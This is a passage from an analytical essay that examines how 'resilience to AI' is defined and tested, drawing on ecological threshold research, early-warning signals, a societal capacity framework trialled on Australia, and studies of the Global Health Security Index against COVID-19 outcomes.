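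Stipulating a definition does not remove the vagueness, because the stipulated definitions differ. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, defines resilience in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the ability to resist. A definition by Anderies and colleagues, which Thorén and Persson quote as uncontroversial, requires a system to sustain a shock and continue to function. If ransomware closes a hospital for a week and the staff then restore its records from backups, the hospital fails the definition by Anderies and colleagues because it stopped functioning, but its recovery counts towards resilience under the other two. If login checks had stopped the attack, that would also count as resilience under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is unclear whether it would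 under RAND's definition, because there would have been no shock to withstand.

### When looseness does damage

Whether a loose word is useful for analysis depends largely on what people do with it after adopting it. Geneticists first used "gene" for whatever carries a trait from parent to offspring. Cytologists and biochemists then looked for the material responsible, and eventually had to abandon the original definition because of what they found. The loose concept started cooperation between these fields because it left open a question that researchers then worked to answer.

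The same looseness can protect a claim from refutation. A minister might announce that the country is resilient to AI-enabled cyberattacks. If an attack then cuts off electricity for three days, the minister can point out that hospitals kept running on generators. If the hospitals close, the minister can instead praise how quickly they reopened. No attack can prove the announcement wrong if the minister chooses what the country had to preserve after seeing what it did preserve.

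A vague word can also let two parties appear to agree when they don't. Suppose an employers' federation and a trade union both sign a pledge to build "a workforce resilient to AI". The federation means workers who change occupation quickly, while the union means workers who keep their current jobs. Their disagreement will reappear as soon as somebody has to decide whether to pay for retraining or for job protection. Signing the pledge may still help if it leads them to meet, but it doesn't resolve any of their differences.

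"AI resilience" already invites misunderstandings of this kind. Woollaston (2026) gathered the views of more than 50 experts for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, a feature in the trade magazine IT Pro, and they could not entirely agree on a meaning. A backup team wants to restore a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something. A security team wants to treat the agent as a new kind of identity, and a governance team wants proof for regulators. The feature was not a formal survey, and most of the experts spoke from their own discipline. Their disagreement resembles the one over quartz and carpets, since each team can explain its meaning in a sentence. But a company that buys an "AI resilience" product expecting to recover lost files could end up with an audit trail. The choice of meaning may also affect how large sums are spent, since Woollaston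 reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society become resilient to AI.

### Resilience of what, to what?

The best-known remedy for this vagueness is to ask "Resilience of What to What?", a question from the title of a 2001 paper on measuring resilience by Carpenter and his co-authors. Answering it means naming a system S and a disturbance D. Thorén's schema adds I, the property the system has to keep, which matters as much as S and D.

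The fish model from the opening section shows why. Define the resilience of S to D, for a given I, as the largest disturbance of kind D after which S still has I. Let D be a sudden loss of fish. If I is staying above the threshold, system B scores 0.6 and system A scores 0.2, so B is three times as resilient. Now suppose the fish are unchanged, but a fishing fleet with thin profits goes bankrupt whenever the stock falls below 0.9. If I is keeping the stock at or above 0.9, both systems score 0.1. If I is instead the ability to make up half of a loss of 0.02 within two units of time, only A has it, because A takes about 1.9 units and B takes about 2.4.

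The choice of S can change the verdict just as much. Jeni Tennison, who works on how organisations use data, spoke about AI at a 2024 workshop on resilience. In *AI and Resilience*, she distinguishes the resilience of AI services, of the operations that use them, and of the people whose lives they affect. One of the operations she discusses is hospital bed management, where AI is sold on efficiency, but a system running at 99 per cent of capacity has almost no slack to absorb a shock. An AI service could therefore keep working perfectly while the hospital that depends on it became easier to overwhelm.

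A claim about general resilience can pass this test without specifying D, as long as it specifies S and I. "Whatever happens, this region's hospitals will keep treating emergencies" names no particular shock, but any shock that closes the emergency wards would prove it false. The test only requires people to state, before the shock arrives, what they have chosen to preserve. It does not settle whether emergency care is the right choice, which is partly a question of values.

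### The test applied to AI

RAND proposes resilience as the central goal of public policy on AI because experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous its adoption will be and what governments should do. It contrasts resilience with governments' do-nothing approach to social media and their present wait-and-see approach to AI, neither of which has helped society withstand pressure from the technology.

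RAND's summary of the paper lists three areas that AI will change: the economy, individuals and communities, and national security. It leaves D broad, since AI's effects have "a wide variety of possibilities", and it doesn't specify any property that an economy or a community has to keep. The paper draws lessons from engineering, psychology and ecology, and people in these fields look for different things. In the fish model, an engineer who cares about speed of return would choose system A, and Holling would choose B. If a town's main employer replaced its staff with AI, a psychologist might find that the young people who moved away are thriving, while someone studying the town itself might find that it is dying. All of them could be right, but a government deciding whether to help people leave or to bring in new employers would need to know which kind of resilience it was aiming for.

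Two other RAND papers use "resilience" differently. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disrupting American technological progress. They treat AI as part of the system to protect, whereas the *Grand Strategy* treats it as the source of the pressure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience as a core element of a competitive national strategy, which suggests preserving something else, a country's position relative to its rivals. Making data centres harder to knock out might serve Frelinger and Mueller's aim but do nothing for a town that had lost its jobs.

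The Carnegie Endowment's paper on American critical infrastructure, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), is easier to fit into the schema. It covers the systems that supply power, water, transport and communications. It compares a bank whose AI model fails, so that someone gets an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility whose AI-enabled control system fails, so that "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The comparison makes clear what has to survive, because anyone can see whether the lights are on.

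The disturbance is less simple, because Pendleton and colleagues worry about both sudden failures and the gradual replacement of human workers by AI, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. In the fish model, a sudden failure would correspond to a loss of fish, and the disappearance of skilled staff to a slow rise in the threshold. The boundary of S is also hard to draw, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that provide these increasingly need AI. An analyst who puts the data centres outside the system could overlook a power cut that disables the AI needed to restore power.

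*The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), a report on the same kind of infrastructure by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, shows how much D matters. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and the disturbance it addresses is attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. These controllers are part of operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes. One of the report's three groups of recommendations concerns AI-enabled defences for this equipment. Such defences could make a power station more resilient to attackers but also more dependent on AI, which is what Pendleton and colleagues warn about. The advice in both reports can be called resilience, and a station manager would have to weigh one disturbance against the other.

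The table fills in the schema for the main applications.

| Application | System S | Disturbance D | Property I | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaz and colleagues | Farmed landscapes and the people who live off them | Drought, pests | Functions such as harvests, pollination and flood control | How much of each function has to survive |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Societal systems", which vary with the risk | AI-related shocks and harms, which its examples make specific | Critical services, in the cyberattack example | I, in the general definition and for job losses |
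| Kasirzadeh | Global civilisation | Whatever shock arrives last | The ability to recover | D, and how to recognise the loss of I |
| RAND, *Grand Strategy* | Economy; individuals and communities; national security | Pressure from AI of many possible kinds | None in the summary | I, and which S comes first in a conflict |
| Pendleton and colleagues | American critical infrastructure | AI failures; growing dependence on AI | Working power, water and other services | The boundary of S, and how long an outage is tolerable |

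D is open in several rows, which need not be a fault, but the gaps under I are more damaging. For job losses, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both unemployment insurance and retraining as examples of measures that could build resilience. Insurance preserves people's incomes, while retraining helps preserve their employment. A country could do well on one and badly on the other, and an assessor could not tell from the word "resilience" which result to report.

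Kasirzadeh's row has a different problem. If resilience is the ability to keep I, and I is the ability to recover, then saying that civilisation has lost its resilience comes close to saying that it can no longer recover because it can no longer recover. Extinction would be an unmistakable loss, but her definition of existential risk also covers unrecoverable decline, which would be harder to recognise. To make the claim informative, she would have to describe the ability to recover in more detail, for example as the capacity of states to restart electricity and food supplies within some number of weeks.

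### Where the charge does damage

Social-ecological analyses mostly escape the charge of vagueness. For example, the worry of Galaz and colleagues can be restated without the word "resilience" as the claim that automated farming may leave fewer species in a landscape, so that a drought does lasting damage to harvests and pollination. Evidence could show this claim to be false. The charge has more force when writers extend the argument from landscapes to the resilience of "people and planet" or of social systems in general, because they seldom say which outcomes would take the place of harvests and pollination.

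The charge of vagueness applies much more to the overall aim of societal-resilience programmes than to their individual measures. Whether screening orders for synthetic DNA catches dangerous ones does not depend on how resilience is defined. But a government with a limited budget must divide it among measures such as offline backups, retraining and disease surveillance, and the goal of "more resilience" does not determine how. A grand strategy is meant to guide such choices, so vagueness in its central goal is a serious defect. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restricting access to AI would make society less resilient has the same weakness. Their point about single points of failure is clear enough to test, but their overall verdict depends on which losses count and how heavily.

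The charge of vagueness is strongest against accumulation accounts, because their conclusion depends on many harms using up the same resilience. The earlier illustration of Kasirzadeh's argument assumed this by having every harm raise the same threshold, so that after seven harms B could no longer survive a shock of 0.3. Suppose instead that the seven harms are spread as evenly as possible over three separate systems like B, such as the financial system, the press and the power grid. The worst-hit system receives three harms, its threshold rises to 0.55 instead of 0.75, and all three systems survive the same shock. Kasirzadeh can reply that finance, politics and infrastructure are connected, so damage to one weakens the others. Her conclusion then depends on how strong those connections are, which the term "society's resilience" does not specify.

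## Have the theory's main claims survived testing?

A claim about resilience can turn out to be false once an analyst has said which system must keep which property through which disturbance. How well the main claims of resilience thinking have survived testing depends on whether we mean the framework or the hypotheses that people draw from it.

The framework is a set of instructions to treat people and ecosystems as one system, look for thresholds, and ask how slow changes affect the safe margin. Nobody can refute an instruction, though following it may waste time. "This lake will turn murky for good if phosphorus passes a certain level" is a hypothesis, and finding the lake still clear well above that level would refute it. Critics who call resilience thinking unfalsifiable are right about the framework, but most frameworks are unfalsifiable. The complaint becomes serious when somebody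 defends a failed hypothesis by appealing to the framework.

### Explaining survival by resilience

If a researcher calls a fishing village resilient only because it survived a hurricane, then saying it survived because it was resilient just repeats the observation. The theory would have fitted a ruined village equally well, as an example of low resilience.

Explanations of this kind are not always circular. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is informative if we already know that other glasses from the same batch break under slight pressure. In the fish model, the safe margin exists before any shock and determines which shocks the stock will survive. Explaining survival by resilience works if the researcher has evidence of resilience other than the survival itself.

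Such evidence is often missing. Townend, French and Nicholls report in *Framing resilience to manage complex environmental systems* (2024) that researchers still assess the resilience of systems that include people almost entirely in qualitative terms. Ecologists who quantify resilience often use an assumed proxy, such as diversity, which may miss essential parts of how the system behaves. A proxy avoids the first circular argument but can create another. If a study scores a landscape as resilient because many species live there, it can't also show that having many species makes landscapes resilient. Testing that claim requires counting the species first and then observing how the landscape responds to a disturbance such as a drought.

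### Do ecosystems have thresholds?

Most of the theory depends on thresholds, and ecologists have good evidence for them in some ecosystems. It is less clear whether thresholds are common enough, and easy enough to find, for managers to plan around.

In 2020 a team of ecologists published a test of whether thresholds are common. They used 36 sets of results from meta-analyses (studies that combine many earlier studies) on how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species. The sets contained 4,601 measurements, each comparing an ecosystem under pressure with one that was not, for example plant growth on fertilised and unfertilised plots. If thresholds are common, a strong pressure should push some ecosystems past them but not others. The responses should then become much more spread out above some level of pressure, and they might also fall into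 two clusters, one for the ecosystems that had shifted and one for the rest.

The size of the response changed with the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and only three of those seemed to show a new kind of response above a threshold: mammals under land-use change, corals under warming, and microbial respiration under fertiliser. None of the 36 sets showed two clusters. In general, ecosystems responded more strongly and more variably as the pressure rose, without any sudden break, and even slight pressures sometimes had large effects.

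The team also tried their methods on simulated data containing thresholds. The tests found the thresholds in clean data, but the two designed to pick out thresholds lost power quickly as random variation increased. Pooling results makes thresholds even harder to detect. If ten lakes each flip from clear to murky, the first at a pollution level of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10, their average condition declines steadily even though no single lake does. The individual results would still form two clusters, but enough variation between lakes would blur the clusters together.

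Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, made a similar point in a published reply. They argued that experiments and observations had documented thresholds in many ecosystems, and that a method that pools cases with different thresholds could not invalidate that evidence. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists is useful even when its position is uncertain. In experiments with fishing communities in Colombia, just knowing that a threshold existed led people to avoid it. A manager who ignores partial evidence of a threshold might cause irreversible damage.

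The original team answered that they had never denied that thresholds exist. But a list of positive cases does not show how common thresholds are, because a case study that finds none is unlikely to be published. The Colombian fishers knew there was a threshold, which managers of real ecosystems rarely do. The team also worried that limits tend to become targets. Fishing quotas regularly exceed the levels scientists recommend, and when scientists give a range, officials set quotas towards the top of it.

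I think both sides are largely right, because they are defending different claims. A few good cases are enough to show that some ecosystems have thresholds, and no number of failures elsewhere could refute that. But the pooled data count heavily against the claim that ecosystems generally have thresholds that managers can find. The original team also pointed out that the idea of a threshold becomes untestable if a missing threshold can always be blamed on too short a period of observation. Anyone who predicts that AI will push a society past a threshold can make the same excuse.

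Lakes provided many of the classic examples of thresholds, but even there thresholds seem to be less common than expected. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) searched long plankton records from nine lakes for critical transitions, which are regime shifts in which a gradual change in conditions carries a system over a threshold that is hard to cross back. A record qualified if it contained two distinct states and the plankton changed abruptly both over time and in relation to conditions such as temperature and nutrients. There were 18 records, one for plant plankton and one for animal plankton in each lake, and four qualified. In Lake Mendota, the animal plankton changed abruptly over time but not in relation to the lake's conditions. Abrupt changes can have other causes, such as an equally abrupt change in the environment,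 so a sudden collapse is weak evidence of a threshold.

### Can slowing recovery give a warning?

A threshold that nobody can locate would be less dangerous if the system behaved differently as it approached, and theory predicts that it often will. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) that the time a system takes to recover from a small disturbance is roughly one divided by its return rate. As a system approaches the kind of threshold that ecologists most often have in mind, that rate falls towards zero, so recovery takes longer. Physicists first described this effect, called critical slowing down, in magnets.

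The fish model shows how it would appear in data. Suppose someone counts the stock once per unit of time while small random disturbances keep moving it away from its healthy level. The return rate is λ = r(1 − a), so without new disturbances, a small gap u would shrink to u·e^(−λ) by the next count. The gap at each count is therefore e^(−λ) times the previous gap, plus the effect of new disturbances. If the disturbances are independent, e^(−λ) is also the correlation between successive counts.

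System A has a return rate of 0.4, which gives a correlation of e^(−0.4), or 0.67. If some slow pressure raises A's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, the safe margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and the return rate falls to 0.1. The correlation then rises to 0.90. The variance, which measures how widely the counts are scattered, is proportional to 1/λ, so it quadruples. An observer who saw the correlation and variance rising could suspect that A was in trouble without knowing its threshold.

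The method can only compare a system with its own past. System B, with a much larger margin of 0.6, has a correlation of 0.74, so it would look closer to collapse than the original A. Even a comparison with the system's own past can fail if its general pace changes. Suppose B's margin halves from 0.6 to 0.3 while its pace r rises from 0.5 to 2. Its return rate then doubles to 0.6, and the correlation falls to 0.55 even though B is closer to collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe ecological models in which recovery does speed up before a collapse. They call the usual signals necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition, but these models suggest that the signals are not always necessary either. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) also showed that fairly simple ecological models can collapse without the most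 common signals. Predicting whether a signal will appear requires detailed knowledge of the mathematics of the collapse, which researchers often get only afterwards.

The signals can also appear when no collapse is coming. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares research on past collapses to a California criminal case. A mathematician testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million, and the court convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The chance that an innocent person would match is different from the chance that a person who matches is innocent, and in a city of millions several people might fit the description.

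Boettiger and Hastings showed how the same mistake could arise in ecology by simulating a population with a threshold under constant conditions. The threshold never moved, so there was no approaching danger to detect, but 266 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then selected only those 266, as a researcher working from historical disasters would, and examined the period just before each collapse. Many showed much stronger upward trends in variance and correlation than unselected simulations. To cross the threshold by luck, a population has to take a run of steps in the same direction, and this run can look like slow recovery. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), extended the warning to any unusually large excursion, whether or not the system ends up in a different state.

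Experiments that follow every case, including those that never collapse, avoid this bias. Boettiger and Hastings also tried fitting a model of an approaching threshold to each of the 266 records. This produced no false alarms, though they did not claim that the approach always avoids the bias.

Tests of warning signals on field data have mostly been discouraging. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes a study by Burthe and colleagues of 126 long records of marine and freshwater life. Rising variance gave a correct warning in 16 of 170 cases and rising correlation in 19 of 152, and false alarms were more common than missed transitions. According to the review, nearly all the negative results in the field come from studies that relied only on slowing down, so other methods might do better. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these methods on 44 series that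 led up to a transition and 242 that did not, preparing the data in whichever way most favoured the signals. Most indicators still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better than those that used one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, show how a signal can exist without being useful. They analysed temperatures from ten beehives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five, which later collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. The researchers scored each indicator by, in effect, how often it was higher in a collapsing hive than in a surviving one. An indicator no better than chance would score 0.5.

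| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A simple fall in temperature did better than either of the theory's signals. The scores are imprecise, because five hives of each kind make only 25 pairs and one unusual hive could change a score by as much as 0.2. But the simulations suggest a reason for the signals' failure that does not depend on the number of hives. Mathematical models of a bee colony have a collapse point, and the signals appear as the colony approaches it, but in the simulations they became statistically detectable only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurement. A one-year record never gave a lasting signal, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

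### Is the adaptive cycle more than a metaphor?

The adaptive cycle is harder to test than thresholds or warning signals because Walker and colleagues allow systems to skip any of its four phases or go backwards. They themselves call the cycle a metaphor.

If the four phases must come in order, only one of the other three can follow any given phase. Ten changes in a row would follow that order by chance about once in 59,000 attempts if each next phase were picked at random, so a system that kept to the order for ten changes would be strong evidence for the theory. With these exceptions, which let systems skip a phase or go backwards, any of the three can come next. Every possible record then fits the theory, so a good fit is not evidence for it.

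Assigning phases in hindsight makes the problem worse. An analyst could say that the AI industry is growing now and predict that it will become rigid as a few companies come to dominate it, then crash and release talent and money for something new. The analyst can say that the conservation phase has ended if the crash comes, or that it is still going on if it doesn't.

A weaker version of the theory would be testable. It might predict that the next phase in the sequence follows more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Analysts would have to assign the phases from measurements agreed in advance, such as how concentrated a system's resources are, without knowing what happened next. Holling's budworm forest comes close to this standard, because foresters can record the age of the fir before an outbreak begins, and a major outbreak in a young stand would count against his explanation.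 But passing that test would support a model of one insect and its trees, without showing that companies or governments go through the same phases.

The main resilience arguments about AI do not need the adaptive cycle. The efficiency that worries Galaz and colleagues resembles the cycle's rigid conservation phase, but their concern is what happens to a simplified landscape in a drought, whether or not a reorganisation follows. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold, so the evidence on thresholds and warnings is much more relevant to it.

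### What would count against the claim about farming?

Galaz and colleagues argue that automation simplifies landscapes and that simpler landscapes cope worse with shocks. They expect the first claim to be hard to show, but that does not make it impossible to refute, and both claims yield predictions.

To test the first step, researchers could follow farms that adopt AI tools and similar farms that don't, starting several years before adoption. The early years matter because large, simple farms may well adopt first, and a survey taken only afterwards would then find AI on simple landscapes even if AI had not simplified them. If crop variety, field size and the number of wild species changed in the same way in both groups for, say, ten years, that would count against the claim.

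The second step fails if simplified farms lose no more of their harvest in a drought than their more diverse neighbours and recover as quickly. Researchers testing this can't use diversity as their measure of resilience, because that would assume the answer. They also can't treat an absence of warning signs as reassuring, since Galaz and colleagues themselves write that regime shifts may emerge without prior warning.

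Only the strongest version of the claim needs a threshold. One of the 36 sets in the 2020 synthesis concerned species loss itself, and there biomass production tended to fall further as a larger share of species disappeared, with no sign of a threshold. This suggests a more modest claim, that each loss of diversity makes the next drought somewhat more damaging. That would still be a harm, and it would be easier to test because it should show up in ordinary dry years, before any landscape collapses.

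### What would count against the accumulation account?

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is harder to refute, partly because it is a claim about what could happen. If a society suffers many AI harms and survives a severe shock, the hypothesis's defenders can say that the threshold was further away than they thought, and nobody can show that they are wrong until somebody locates the threshold.

One implication of her account could be tested sooner. If AI harms are wearing down a society's ability to recover, shocks of the same size should do more damage as the harms build up. Researchers could compare power cuts, bank failures or cyberattacks of similar severity across many countries and several decades. The hypothesis would be less plausible if damage and recovery times did not grow where AI harms had accumulated, or grew no faster there than elsewhere. The researchers would have to decide in advance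 what counts as an AI harm and how long to wait, because otherwise they could always explain a negative result by saying the effect had not appeared yet.

A positive result would support only part of her argument. Shocks could become steadily more damaging without a threshold, as the ecological data suggest often happens under environmental pressure. That would make the world poorer and less stable, but it would not show that civilisation was approaching a point from which it could not recover.

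The simulations that Kasirzadeh suggests could show which assumptions produce a collapse, but not that those assumptions are true. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* criticises existing network models for this reason. In most of them, the thresholds and the strength of the connections between systems come from expert judgement rather than data, which limits what the models can predict. Kasirzadeh's argument relies heavily on both quantities.

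The monitoring she proposes would also need reliable warning signs, which can be tested against the long record of financial crashes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found no critical slowing down before crashes and concluded that they are not critical transitions. Variability rose strongly before every known crash, but it also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed, and nobody could have used it to predict when a crash would come. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transitions.

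Even a much better signal would leave a regulator with a difficult decision. Suppose that 5 of 100 countries are close to a threshold and a monitoring system detects four of them. If it also raises false alarms for one in five of the other 95, or 19 countries, only 4 of its 23 warnings are correct. Whether such a system is worth having depends on how people respond to its warnings. Proverbio and colleagues think that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper take preventive action. A government that responded to every alarm by imposing emergency controls on its economy would be wrong more than four times out of five.

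## Can a society's resilience to AI be measured?

Warning signals come from watching how a system behaves over time, but an assessor can also measure, before any shock, the things that should help a society cope, such as hospital beds, trained staff and emergency plans. Researchers already score countries this way for epidemics. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon and two co-authors published in 2025, applies the method to AI.

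Gandhi and colleagues start from a gap in how companies judge risk. A company can test whether its model helps people write malicious code, but the test doesn't measure whether hospitals keep offline backups. The same model could therefore do far more harm in one country than in another.

### From concepts to indicators

In the first of the method's two steps, an assessor defines the features that should make harm more or less likely. Gandhi and colleagues sort these into three categories. Vulnerability means background conditions that predispose a society to harm, such as poverty or poor public services. Coping capacity means the resources and systems that help a society respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity means policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term, and it includes transformation, as it does in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

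Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so in the second step the assessor picks indicators to stand in for them. The prototype covers two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. These are some of its indicators:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of firms that have had incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
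| Coping capacity | Incident response; patch adoption rates; number of developers on GitHub | Emergency plans; stockpiled medicines; trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI-enabled defence | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; threat sharing; citizen preparedness |

Economic development, the capacity of the state, and democracy and peace count towards vulnerability for both risks.

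Some of these indicators are close to what they represent. A country that installs software patches quickly, for example, leaves attackers fewer openings. Others are more distant, such as the number of a country's users on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This figure stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, so a game developer counts as much as someone who defends a power grid. The share of firms that have had cyber incidents is ambiguous, because a high figure could mean that attacks are frequent or that firms are good at detecting them.

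The categories also overlap. A hospital bed is part of both a country's background conditions and its response. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two cleanly, but they decided this would be too hard to put into practice.

In Thorén's terms, the system S is a country and the disturbance D is an attack that uses advanced AI. The indicators describe what might help the country, but the framework does not specify the property I, which would be a level of service or safety that the country has to keep. This caused trouble as soon as the team tried the framework on a real country.

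### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. Their aim was to learn what problems an assessor would run into, so they did not calculate an overall score. The main problem was the lack of a baseline. Without a definition of adequate resilience or comparable scores for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough.

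Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. Most of the entries for chemical and biological attacks came from the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of disease. Australia ranked second in the world on the index's measure of responsible science and research that could be misused, with a score of 50 per cent. The index also noted that Australia had no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale, which was the most relevant fact and could not be seen from the rank.

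For cyberattacks, the team found no index with useful published scores for its separate parts. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. Yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

The team filled other gaps with whatever it could find. Australia scored 100 per cent for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. That is weak evidence of readiness for chemical weapons, and in a small survey only two of six Queensland hospitals had held chemical or biological training in the previous year. The entry for Australia's 2018 plan for such emergencies includes a B minus that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, gave it against a NATO standard. A health ministry cannot tell from such a grade which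 part of the plan to fix.

Much of the information was also old, and the assessment covers only one date. In the fish model, a single count that found a healthy stock would not show that the threshold was rising. Repeated assessments would at least show which way the indicators were moving. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding data over time.

The trial also revealed a kind of exposure that the indicators would largely miss, which is dependence on a single software supplier. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, causing losses of more than one billion Australian dollars. The prototype measures reliance on digital services by how many people use the internet and bank online, so two countries could score the same on both even if one of them ran most of its services on one supplier's software.

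### Adding up the scores

An overall score would make countries easier to compare, but somebody would have to decide how much each category counts. Suppose that country A scores 80 out of 100 for coping and 40 for adaptation, while country B scores 50 and 65. Country A ranks higher if the two categories count equally, and country B ranks higher if adaptation counts twice as much as coping.

| Way of combining the scores | Country A | Country B |
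|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 57.5 |
| Weights of 0.3 for coping and 0.7 for adaptation | 52 | 60.5 |
| Square root of the two scores multiplied together | 56.6 | 57.0 |

Neither country has changed between the rows. If w is the weight on coping, A leads when 80w + 40(1 − w) > 50w + 65(1 − w), or when w is above 5/11 (about 0.45). A small disagreement about weights can therefore reverse the ranking.

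The choice of weights depends partly on when the shock will come. A programme to train specialists over five years is of little use against an attack next month, so coping should count for nearly everything in that case. Adaptation should count for much more if attacks will continue for a decade. A ranking that does not explain its weights therefore contains an unstated forecast of when shocks will come and how long they will last.

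The last row of the table depends on a different assumption, about how to combine the scores. Adding them lets A's strong coping make up for its weak adaptation. Multiplying them penalises the imbalance, and a country with no capacity in one category would score zero. The right method depends on how the capacities work together in a real emergency. Researchers could learn this, and estimate the weights, by comparing scores with what happened to many countries in the same kind of shock. AI has not caused such a shock, but COVID-19 made this comparison possible for the Global Health Security Index.

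### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The index appeared in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its deaths per million people by the middle of 2020. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a useful preparedness score should correlate negatively with deaths. If anything, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million.

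Later studies had mixed results. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Higher index scores were associated with more deaths in seven studies and fewer deaths in three, and had no significant link to deaths in three. These add up to 13 because one study found that the relationship reversed during the pandemic.

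The timing of the measurement can reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early on, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Stopping the count in the first months would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from waiting a year.

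Reported deaths are also a poor basis for comparison. Countries with good laboratories and registries, which tend to score well, find and report more of their deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and age is the strongest risk factor for dying of COVID-19. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both. They accounted for under-reporting by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. They then adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number expected if its residents had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age.

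A hypothetical example shows how much the second correction can matter. Suppose that in the reference country the disease kills 1 in 10,000 people under 65 and 1 in 100 of those over 65. Expected deaths would be 2,080 per million in a country where 20 per cent of people are over 65, and 595 per million in one where 5 per cent are. If the older country loses 1,500 people per million and the younger one 900, the older country has the higher death rate but the lower ratio of actual to expected deaths, at 0.72 against 1.51.

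Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. The relationship also held when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. This is the best evidence that the index measures something useful, but a correlation of −0.39 means that the score accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The result also disappeared when the team replaced its excess-death estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which Ledesma and colleagues say rely more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that publish the index, according to the GHS Index website, which makes independent confirmation more valuable.

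*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made similar corrections but reached a different conclusion. It studied 177 countries, adjusting for under-reporting, age, income, altitude and several other conditions. None of the preparedness indices it tested had a meaningful link with either the share of people who caught the virus or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust was linked to fewer infections. If the links were causal, and every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark, the world might have had about 40 per cent fewer infections. Assuming causation is a large step, however, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

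### Preparedness or wealth?

Differences in income account for much of the disagreement. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, and the link weakened within each group. Jang and colleagues concluded that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among countries at a similar economic level.

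Splitting the sample also makes a real relationship harder to detect. With 30 countries, a test at the usual significance level would miss a true correlation of −0.39 more than four times in ten. If rich countries did better because they could afford laboratories and trained epidemiologists, then their wealth saved lives through preparedness, and adjusting for income could hide that effect.

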